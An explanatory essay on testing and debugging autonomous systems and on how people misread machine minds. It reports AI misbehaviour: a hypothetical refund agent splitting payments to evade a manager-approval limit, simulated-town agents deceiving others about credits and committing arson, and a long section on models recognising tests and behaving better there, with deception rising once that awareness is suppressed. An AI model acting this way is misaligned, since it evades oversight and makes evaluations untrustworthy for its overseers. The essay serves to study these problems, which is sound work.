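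These people would agree about what happened but differ over which parts of the situation they treat as fixed. The hospital had a similar choice between repairing its payroll program and replacing its time clocks. The operator's inattention is probably the least useful answer for an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash. The NTSB itself describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

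### Repairs with side effects

Uber could not simply reverse the design choices that contributed to the crash, because each had a purpose. The pause kept the car from braking for hazards that were not there, and sudden braking is dangerous too. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Uber therefore shortened the pause in stages and checked the effect before removing it.

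Uber reported that hard braking because of false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. The result is reassuring about slow driving on that loop, but it is little evidence of how often false alarms would cause hard braking on faster roads.

Volvo's emergency braking had also been off, because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brake module had no rule for what to do if both systems sent it commands. Switching Volvo's system back on without other changes could have caused new failures, so Uber had to move its radars to another frequency and agree with Volvo on when each system would take priority.

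Rerunning old tests is also a weaker check on such repairs than it was for the payroll program. If the repaired car brakes half a second earlier, the cars behind it react differently, and it faces a situation that was not in the earlier test. A different result may mean that the repair caused a new fault, that the traffic developed differently, or that the test was flaky all along.

### Finding the mistake in an agent's log

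Failures of language-model agents raise the same questions, especially when several agents share a task. Suppose three agents organise a business trip. The first reads the date 03/04 in an invitation as 3 April, but the sender meant 4 March. The second books flights for April. The third, instructed to check the booking, compares it only with the first agent's notes and approves it.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) examines whether language models can find the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which the decisive error occurred, since people need a lot of time to do this by hand. It describes three methods:

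- All at once: the model reads the task and the whole log, then names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the log, then does the same with that half until one step is left.

For a log of 64 steps, reading everything at once takes one answer from the model, judging step by step takes up to 64, and repeatedly halving the log takes six. Errors accumulate when a method needs several answers. If the model picks the correct half 90% of the time, it gets all six choices right only 53% of the time. If it wrongly objects to 5% of harmless steps and the real mistake is at step 40, the step-by-step method reaches that step without a false objection only 14% of the time. The step-by-step method also judges each step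 without the later ones, so booking flights for April looks sensible even if a later step shows that the trip is in March. Reading everything at once avoids both problems, but it requires the model to keep track of a long log, which the AI judges in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* had difficulty doing.

A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still need a definition of "decisive". One option is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the example, this is the first agent's misreading of the date. But the trip would also have gone well if the third agent, the checker, had looked at the invitation. Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and the system's owner may prefer to repair the checker, because a better checker would catch other agents' mistakes too.

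### Recordings, replays and altered reruns

All of this work depends on a good trace. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) want developers to be able to follow a robot's action back to the sensor reading that triggered it. They note that misbehaviour is often easier to recognise than to diagnose.

Recording data from an autonomous system can change how the system behaves. Huai and colleagues found that saving the planner's inputs from inside the module added about 50 milliseconds to each plan, which normally took about 220. A car that takes 23% longer to plan may not fail in the same way. Their tool, DeFT, instead records the messages the modules already send to each other, and works out afterwards which ones the planner used for each plan.

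By feeding these messages back to the planner, DeFT exactly reproduced 224,888 of some 231,000 plans, while rerunning the whole scenarios reproduced about 1,100 on average. DeFT also recreated the faulty plan in all 658 collision scenarios, on every repeat. These results are strong evidence that Apollo's planner behaves consistently and that the variation comes from which inputs reach it and when.

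A developer can use such a replay to study a single bad decision repeatedly. It is less useful for checking a repair, because the test passes once the planner stops producing the faulty plan, even if the new plan is wrong in another way. The recorded messages also don't show what would have happened next if the robot had followed the new plan. If we play the grid robot's sensor readings to a robot that turns left instead of right, the readings after the first turn come from cells that the second robot is not in.

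To find out what would have happened, the developer has to restore the whole situation and let it continue. A simulator can save the position of every car along with the program's memory. Similarly, a harness can save a language-model agent's conversation and files, but it cannot restore the outside world, since websites change and the agent cannot take back emails it has sent. Recorded web pages can replace the live ones, but only until the agent opens a page that the original run never visited.

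With a saved state, the developer can run a counterfactual test by changing one step and seeing whether the outcome changes. This is the most direct evidence of what a step contributed, but nondeterminism means that it takes many runs. Suppose an agent fails 80% of the time from a certain point, and correcting one step reduces this to 50%. The developer needs about 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 50 suspicious steps this way takes about 2,000 runs, plus those of the original version. It makes sense to have a language model suggest a few likely steps first and then check them with reruns, since a wrong suggestion wastes only some computing time.

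Sometimes a failure may not come from any single step. Suppose Uber's software had classified the woman in Tempe as a "pedestrian" instead of a "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the crash. Because this would still have been a new classification, the software would have ignored her earlier positions. It would then have had about half a second to work out that she was crossing before it was too late to stop.

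## What changes when the system learns, meets other agents or recognises a test?

To rerun an agent from a saved state, a developer needs the model and the notes the agent had at the time. A week later, the provider may have replaced the model, and the agent will have added to its notes. These changes make debugging harder, and they are a bigger problem for testing because customers are now using a somewhat different agent from the one that passed the tests.

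### A different system after the test

Unlike a payroll program, which stays the same until a programmer edits it, an agent can change its behaviour while its harness is unchanged. Its developer may train the model further, which alters the numbers that determine the model's output, or the model's supplier may switch customers to a new version. Even with a fixed model, the agent can change its own behaviour by writing to its memory.

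Suppose a refund agent passes 500 tests that each start with an empty notes file. In the agent's second week of service, the payment system rejects a $120 refund because anything above $50 needs a manager's approval. The agent then makes three payments of $40, which go through, and writes in its notes that splitting large refunds works. From then on it splits every large refund, and no manager sees any of them. If the engineers repeat their 500 tests with empty notes, the agent will pass again.

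They would have a better chance of finding the problem if they copied the agent along with its current notes and tested the copy. Testing the live agent would fill its notes with made-up customers.

Further training can change a model in ways its developers did not ask for. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared successive versions of Olmo3, a family of models whose intermediate training stages are open to researchers. The base version has only learned to continue text. Its developers then train it on example answers, on preferences between answers, and finally on reasoning before it answers. The researchers gave the models questions from an honesty benchmark, and another language model judged whether each response showed any sign that the model took the question for a test. This table gives the share of responses that did, for models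 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters:

| Training stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preferences | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

A tester who measured the larger base model and assumed the result still held after the final stage would have been wrong by a factor of almost seven. The smaller model's rate rose, fell and rose again, so the direction of the next change is hard to guess too. Most of the signs were weak or ambiguous. All these stages come before a model's release, but a developer who trains a released model further uses the same kinds of methods and has no reason to expect that only the intended behaviour will change.

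If the system keeps changing, engineers need to test it continuously, repeating the tests after each update and, if the agent has a memory, at intervals in between. This works well for common failures but is slow for uncommon ones. If an update raises an agent's failure rate from 1% to 3%, engineers need about 770 test tasks before the update and 770 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. At 100 tasks a day, the second batch takes eight days, so it makes sense to give the update to a few customers first. For rarer failures, it is often easier to limit what the agent can do. The payment system could add up each customer's refunds for the day before it applies the $50 limit, which would stop the agent from getting around the limit by splitting refunds, whatever its notes contain.

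### Cars that honk at cars

A system that has not changed can still behave differently when it meets others. In the summer of 2024, Waymo started parking its driverless taxis overnight next to blocks of flats in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) quotes a neighbour who was woken in the middle of the night by the cars honking at each other.

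Waymo cars honked at each other in a company car park at night because of a safety feature, according to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*. A Waymo car sounds its horn when another vehicle reverses towards it, to prevent low-speed collisions. On a street, the other vehicle usually has a driver who hears the horn and stops. In the car park, the other vehicle was also a Waymo car, and all the cars had to manoeuvre in and out of their spaces. A company spokesperson said the feature had worked well in the city, but Waymo had not expected it to go off so often in its own car parks.

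Both rules are reasonable, since a car should warn a vehicle that backs towards it and sometimes has to reverse to park. The trouble comes from many cars following both rules in one place. Two cars form one pair that can get in each other's way, while 40 cars form 780 pairs. A test of one Waymo car among human drivers includes no such pairs, however long it lasts. Engineers may need several attempts to fix the problem even after they find the cause. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it had identified the cause and was working on a fix, but according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, the honking continued after at least two software updates.

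Cars can also affect each other without meeting. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at around the same time that a backlog built up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. The confirmation procedure dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts.

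A queue can grow very suddenly once requests arrive faster than they can be answered. Suppose a support centre can answer 20 requests a minute from cars. At 15 requests a minute, the cars hardly wait. At 30, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Each car is as cautious as it was on the test track, but with twice the traffic, its short pause has become long enough to block the road.

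Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the system came to coping. Its remedy is to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross "more decisively". This should shorten the queue of requests, but it may also remove some checks that prevented mistakes. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence about whether the cars need those checks, since some of the crossings presumably followed a confirmation.

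Testers can also be wrong about which agents can interact. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated test agents had coordinated with one another.

### Fifteen days in five simulated towns

Engineers can predict that Waymo cars will meet other Waymo cars, but it is harder to foresee what happens when language-model agents from several companies share an environment for weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at Emergence AI, a company that develops agents for businesses, built a simulated town to study this (*Emergence World*, 2026).

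The town has more than 40 locations, and each agent has over 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places, such as voting at the town hall. Agents keep a record of events, a diary and a list of their relationships with others. An agent shuts down for good if it runs out of energy or if the others vote to remove it. The rules prohibit theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still lets agents punch, steal and burn buildings down.

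The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Everything else was the same at the start. The table shows how many agents were still active in each single-model town at the end, and what share of each model's actions were punches, thefts or arson.

| Model | Agents left, own town | Violations, own town | Violations, mixed town |
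|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The mixed town ended with three agents. The Grok town was empty within four days, after a burst of violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but never cast a vote, so they must have run out of energy. They would have scored well on a safety test that counted only violations.

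By contrast, agents in the Claude town committed no violence, theft or arson and added 32 articles to the town's constitution. But they also produced the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits, claiming to have none left, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The Grok town had four such cases, but it lasted only four days. The researchers checked possible deceptions against the records. In the mixed town, a language model had flagged 28, and they could confirm only 12. Some of the false alarms were agents truthfully reporting a theft.

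Akkil and colleagues' main conclusion is that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, so safety is a property of the whole population. The best evidence is that Grok's violation rate in a mixed-model town was about a tenth of its rate in a Grok-only town. They suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained it. However, they also say that the two Claude agents in the same mixed town behaved well among a "high-violation majority", and the two descriptions cannot both be right. A simpler explanation is that the Grok agents in the single-model town had violent neighbours to retaliate against. The comparison is also between a town that lasted four days and one that ran for 15.

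The numbers are also small. The mixed town had three Grok agents, and one committed nine of their ten violations. The increase for Claude comes from three actions by one agent. The three Gemini agents ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, although they shared a model and a town, so an agent's role and history may matter a lot.

The paper reports one representative run for each town. Its researchers ran each version several times and say the overall outcomes were similar, but they make no statistical claims and warn against ranking the models. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best. Their employer, Emergence, has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told the Verdict journalist Mishra that language models need mathematically verified controls around them, which the company develops. He also called the study early research.

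Even so, it supports the claim that a result from one population may not hold in another. A company that plans to run its agents alongside other companies' agents should therefore test them in that mixture. The towns' violation counts diverged within the first week, which suggests that continuous testing could give an early warning. Five towns are too few to say how reliable the warning would be.

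### When the system can tell that it is in a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

Engineers at Volkswagen wrote that software deliberately, but language models can pick up a similar ability from training without anybody programming it. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in service, so the test may not predict its behaviour there. A larger sample doesn't help, because every run in it is a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which develops a method for noticing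 when a model's tendencies change, calls this problem "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

Researchers look for evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in what it writes, including its reasoning, or by looking for a signal in its internal activity. Heidari and colleagues did both with six open models. For the internal signal, they reused 16 pairs of prompts from a study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference between the model's activations in the two cases to get a direction, then measured how far along it the activations for other prompts lay.

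At each model's best layer, this measure ranked a real user's prompt above a test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result may partly reflect differences in style between real conversations and benchmark questions. At least 93.9% of each model's written responses showed no sign that the model was aware of a test. The internal measure and the written responses barely agreed on which prompts looked like tests. A tester who relies on only one of them could therefore miss most of what the other detects.

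The Olmo figures show that stated awareness can grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported a steeper rise, from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run.

Companies now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes significant rates of awareness, which the models did not always put into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published three weeks later, reports significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models. Measures of this awareness can disagree. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, while one automated audit suggested the opposite and Anthropic concluded that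 the audit was wrong.

The most detailed figures concern Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial digest of its system card, Anthropic found internal signs of awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. It also broke the results down by turn, meaning one response within a conversation:

| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
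|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Internal and stated | 0.3% |

Excluding ambiguous turns, a reader with only the text would have caught about one in seven of the turns in which the model was aware that it might be in a test. But the internal method also missed nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the model said this outright, so the true rate of awareness could be higher than either method's estimate.

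### Recognising a test and acting on it

A test is still valid if a model recognises it but behaves exactly as it would have anyway. Some published scores do not clearly separate recognising a test from changing behaviour because of it. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of how often a model both recognised a test and adjusted its responses, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's lower score to weaker reasoning, so a future version that reasons better might well score higher.

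To find out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief while keeping the task the same. The easiest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The models then mentioned tests more often, and their bias fell sharply. This shows that these models can act on such information. It also suggests that they had not been treating the original prompts as tests, because otherwise the note would have told them nothing new.

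Researchers can also suppress the internal signal. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic weakened an internal feature associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, from longform.social, summarises a similar experiment. Suppressing the signal increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, even though under 1% of Opus 4.7's ordinary audit transcripts mentioned a test.

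These experiments are fairly strong evidence that awareness made the models look better than they were. But suppressing a feature may have effects besides stopping the model from recognising the test. A model less alert to suspicious content might also be easier to trick in ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues also found that pushing activations too far can make a model return nothing.

The Opus 4.7 result affects how we should read other tests of the model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave several models tasks in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute names increasing evaluation awareness as a concern. A score of zero is less reassuring for a model that becomes more deceptive when it cannot tell it is being tested, though Opus 4.7 may simply be better behaved.

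Other studies have found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements about testing in the reasoning of open models and found that the models' answers changed slightly at most. But it also cites the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which the same kind of change altered how often models took covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests when they had reason to think their answers were observed and when they did not.

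Part of the disagreement may come from treating all test awareness as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined which kind of test the model Qwen3-32B mentioned in its reasoning. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. A study that averages over both kinds of awareness could find almost no effect, even if each kind strongly changed the model's answers.

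Training models to stop mentioning tests would not be enough either, because a model can act on awareness it does not state. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning. It still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65 points. Because the researchers trained this behaviour into the models, the experiment does not show how often ordinary models act on unstated awareness.

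Testers can make their tests harder to recognise, perhaps best by first making the task more plausible. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. For example, perfectly imitating a company's email system may achieve little if the agent's first task is one no company would assign.

When a model recognises a test, evaluators should sometimes withhold a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. If the model had mentioned the test less often, the evaluator would probably have given a verdict, even if the test was affecting the model's behaviour.

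## How do people read minds into machines, and where do they go wrong?

An evaluator who writes that a model "knew" it was in a test is using theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and knowledge to others. So is an owner who says that the vacuum cleaner thinks the rug is a hole. Researchers disagree about how this ability works, but the main accounts agree on why it is hard to apply to machines.

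### Two accounts of mindreading

Suppose Anna leaves her keys on the hall table and goes into the garden, and her brother then moves them to a drawer. Most adults will say at once that she will look for them on the table when she comes back. Psychologists use stories like this to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs.

According to theory-theory, we predict what someone will do by using a folk theory of how people behave, with rules of thumb such as "people look for things where they last saw them". According to simulation theory, we use our own mind as a model. To predict where someone will look for their keys, we imagine that we left the keys on the table and saw nobody move them, and then notice where we would look. Many researchers think people do both.

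The two accounts predict different mistakes. People who share a wrong folk theory will make the same wrong prediction, while people who simulate will err toward their own tastes. For example, someone who loves parties may overestimate how much a shy colleague will enjoy one. But both methods depend on the other mind being similar to ours. The folk theory's rules describe people, and a simulation is useful only if the other mind would do roughly what ours does in the same situation.

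Even between people, mindreading works better when they are alike, according to *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, a research review by van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025). Autistic and non-autistic people each seem to have less trouble understanding members of their own group, and sometimes misread the other. But all people have much the same senses, need food and water, and know this about each other, while an AI system shares none of this with its users.

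The review also points out that people often predict each other without thinking about minds. If a colleague asks you to open a window, you probably get up out of habit. You wonder about their reasons only when you notice that they are sitting closer to the window than you are. Similarly, a chess program called Maia learned from human games to predict players' moves without representing what the players are thinking. In positions with several sensible options, it is right about half the time.

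### Two triangles and a circle

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. Many viewers described a large triangle bullying a smaller one. According to the blog post *Beavers, Brains & Chat Bots* (2024), 33 of the 34 original viewers told a human story, and only one described the film in terms of geometry.

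According to the blog post, open-ended instructions also tend to produce more human-like descriptions. But people can tell a story about a triangle without believing that it has feelings. *Position* (2024), a paper that criticises exaggerated claims about AI, treats anthropomorphism (the tendency to attribute human characteristics to other things) as a matter of degree. It ranges from using a convenient metaphor to believing that a machine has emotions and thoughts.

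Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) write in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* that non-specialists have either little theory of mind for robots or one based on science fiction. People therefore fall back on a "default other agent theory", which assumes that the robot has human-like motivations. They suggest that this tendency evolved because an ancestor who mistook the wind for a predator lost a few seconds, while one who mistook a predator for the wind might have died.

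This is plausible, but they argue it from the literature and ran no experiment of their own. A good test would compare people's predictions of a machine's behaviour with what they would do themselves and with what the machine does.

### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. Suppose we want to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we work out what every transistor will do from its present state and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but impractical. From the design stance, we assume that the computer runs as its makers intended and work through its program. This is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven, and the prediction fails if the clock is broken. From the intentional stance, we ask what a rational player in the computer's position would believe and want. If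 its queen is under attack, we assume that it wants to win and predict that it will probably move the queen.

Dennett went further than recommending this as a shortcut. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. One objection is that this makes beliefs too cheap. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, and then correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett discussed this example himself, and answered that we already knew the lectern would stay where it was. The attribution has to give us predictions that we could not easily get otherwise, as it does for the chess computer. (Researchers have since developed numerical tests of when it is useful to attribute goals to a system.)

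Critics also object that successfully predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it doesn't show that it has them. We could predict a puppet's behaviour just as well this way, but the beliefs would belong to the puppeteer.

A tester can use Dennett's standard without taking a side on this. By that standard, "it thinks the rug is a hole" explains the vacuum cleaner's behaviour better than "it dislikes the dining room". When predictions from the intentional stance fail, Dennett advises going down to the design stance and looking at how the machine works, as the engineer who knows about the infrared sensors does.

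### Whose theory of whose mind?

In AI research, "theory of mind" can mean several different things. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) try to separate them in their position paper, *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*. A language model that passes a false-belief test has predicted what a person in a story would do, but this does not show that the model has beliefs of its own. When people work with an AI system, they understand it by attributing human traits to it, while the system relies on a statistical model of them.

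Good scores on one kind of question do not guarantee good scores on another. Yin and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of questions about characters' mental states, but only about 50% of questions about what the characters would do next and 15% of questions that required judging their behaviour. They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people shared a task with an AI agent. Giving the agent a theory of mind did not significantly affect the team's performance, but people's understanding of the agent did matter.

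Yin and colleagues also conclude that language models only match patterns and have no genuine understanding. Their evidence for this is weaker, since it includes failures of models that are several generations old. Van der Meulen and colleagues make a more careful point with the example of someone who holds a door open for a colleague. The person may have thought about what the colleague wants, or may hold doors open out of habit. Nobody can tell which from this one action, and the same is true of a machine.

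### Wrong motives

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), He, Shorrer and Xia tested whether people expect a machine to want what people want. In January 2025, they gave 300 Americans nine economic problems with real money at stake. They then asked them to predict what an AI chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) would choose on behalf of a human user, and paid a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The table shows the averages for five of the problems.

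| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance to triple the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

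In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues measured this with

r = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

where P is the average prediction, Y is GPT-4o's average choice and X is the average human choice. A score of 1 means that people predicted GPT-4o perfectly, and 0 means that they predicted a typical human. For the gift out of 100 tokens, P is about 17 tokens from Y and 4 from X, so r is about 0.2. This was the highest score, and the lowest was 0.08. Even these scores are a little generous, because the formula ignores direction. In the first bet, people thought the AI would bet more than they did, and it bet far less, but r is still 0.15.

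Predictions also depended on who made them. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than the average person predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. The same pattern appeared in a problem people had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. Simulation theory would predict this. However, a generous person may also have a folk theory that most people are generous, so the result doesn't settle which account is right.

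In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted what human participants would choose. They projected their own preferences about as strongly as the first group, but their predictions were much better. They predicted a gift of 24 tokens out of 100, and the true average was 20. Predictions about GPT-4o were off by 17 tokens. The two groups differed in age and other ways, so the comparison is not exact. But it suggests that people used much the same method in both cases, and that it worked for predicting other people because other people resemble them.

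GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers made it answer without reasoning first, so a newer model might choose more as people expect. He and colleagues think that self-projection is more likely to persist. That seems plausible because if a generous person and a mean one both expect the same AI to choose as they would, at least one of them must be wrong, however good the AI is.

They also show mathematically that such mistakes can make a better AI worse for its users. Suppose you have to make a decision you are too busy to look into, and the harm from a mistake is the square of its size. Your usual choice is typically off by 10, so the harm is 100. An AI would be off by 21, but you overestimate how close its choices are to yours and expect it to be off by half as much, 10.5. That would mean a harm of about 110, so you decide for yourself. Then the company improves the AI, and it is off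 by 19. You now expect an error of 9.5 and a harm of about 90, so you let the AI decide. The actual harm is 361, compared with 100 if you had made your usual choice. The experiment did not test this, because its participants could not delegate decisions.

### Wrong beliefs about what a robot sees and knows

People also misjudge what a machine can perceive. If a robot has a face, people may assume it sees with its eyes, even when its working sensor is a laser near the floor. The laser beam may pass through a glass door that a person would recognise by its frame and handle. Robots perceive the world differently from people, who may not readily understand a robot's perspective. Thellman and de Graaf call this the perceptual belief problem in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*.

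They only describe this problem, but they tested a related mistake. A first-order belief is about the world, such as that a ball is under the red cup. A second-order belief is about somebody's mind, such as that a person is trying to deceive you. They showed 155 people a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, and a ball under a blue cup. While Pepper was distracted and looking away, a human moved the ball to a red cup.

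Nineteen percent of the viewers explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the human was deceiving it. The robot, Pepper, probably can't form such a belief, since robots of this kind act on beliefs about objects and do not generally reason about what people believe. The mistake may affect how people treat the robot, since the viewers who made it were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. We can't tell whether one caused the other, because people who are quick to see deception may also be quick to reject a bad deal.

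Watching a machine more closely doesn't necessarily help. Wortham and colleagues cite a 2006 study of robots in an American hospital, where nurses kept asking why the robots did what they did and whether they themselves had done something wrong, and sometimes mistook the robots' correct behaviour for an error.

### Trained pilots and their autopilots

Airline pilots train extensively on their aircraft but can still misunderstand the automation. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots who used a flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a route from a stored plan. They surveyed pilots about their experience and observed others in a simulator. The pilots generally handled routine tasks well. They had more trouble in unusual situations with little time to think, often because they had lost track of the system's mode or did not fully understand how its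 modes worked. When the system does something the pilot did not expect, researchers call it an automation surprise.

A system's mode determines what it does with an instruction. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, and 87 people died. The pilots used the same knob to set either the angle or the speed of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators thought it likely that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees but had the system in the other mode, where the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute. That is about four times as fast as an airliner normally descends at that angle.

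Pilots can make this kind of mistake without believing that an autopilot has feelings. They are used to working with other pilots, and a human co-pilot who heard such an instruction during a normal approach would probably ask whether the captain meant it. The autopilot had no input that told it what the crew intended, and it carried out the instruction that matched its mode.

### From one right answer to the next

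People have to judge which tasks a language model can do, usually from only a few of its earlier answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from these answers. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had done on a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

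For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did change their estimate, they were sometimes badly wrong. In one example, Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out where a football player ended up after several players had swapped positions. People then became more confident that it would correctly answer a nearly identical question, but it got that one wrong.

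Vafa and colleagues explain how such mistakes can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People who try model A soon learn to use it only for arithmetic, so all its answers are right. People who see model B solve a multivariable calculus problem conclude that it can do any mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

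They claim to find this effect in real models when mistakes have serious consequences, but their evidence is thin. In the setting with the highest stakes, GPT-4 scored 0.379, the worst of eight models, but the others scored only 0.381 to 0.392. The scores also rely on a small language model's estimate of what people would believe. This setting puts almost all the weight on questions the models got wrong, so the scores imply that people would have put the chance of a correct answer to those questions at a little over 60%, whichever model was answering. This seems more important than GPT-4's last place.

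*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that many of these mistakes arise because people expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do. In the study, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for people, but the problems it failed were not especially the ones that people found hard. Participants who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on those problems. Human difficulty affected their predictions about half as strongly as when they predicted another person's results, but the effect should have been close to zero. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

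The same assumption affects how people divide work between humans and AI. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy is to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. At the end, they chose who would do ten more problems of each type.

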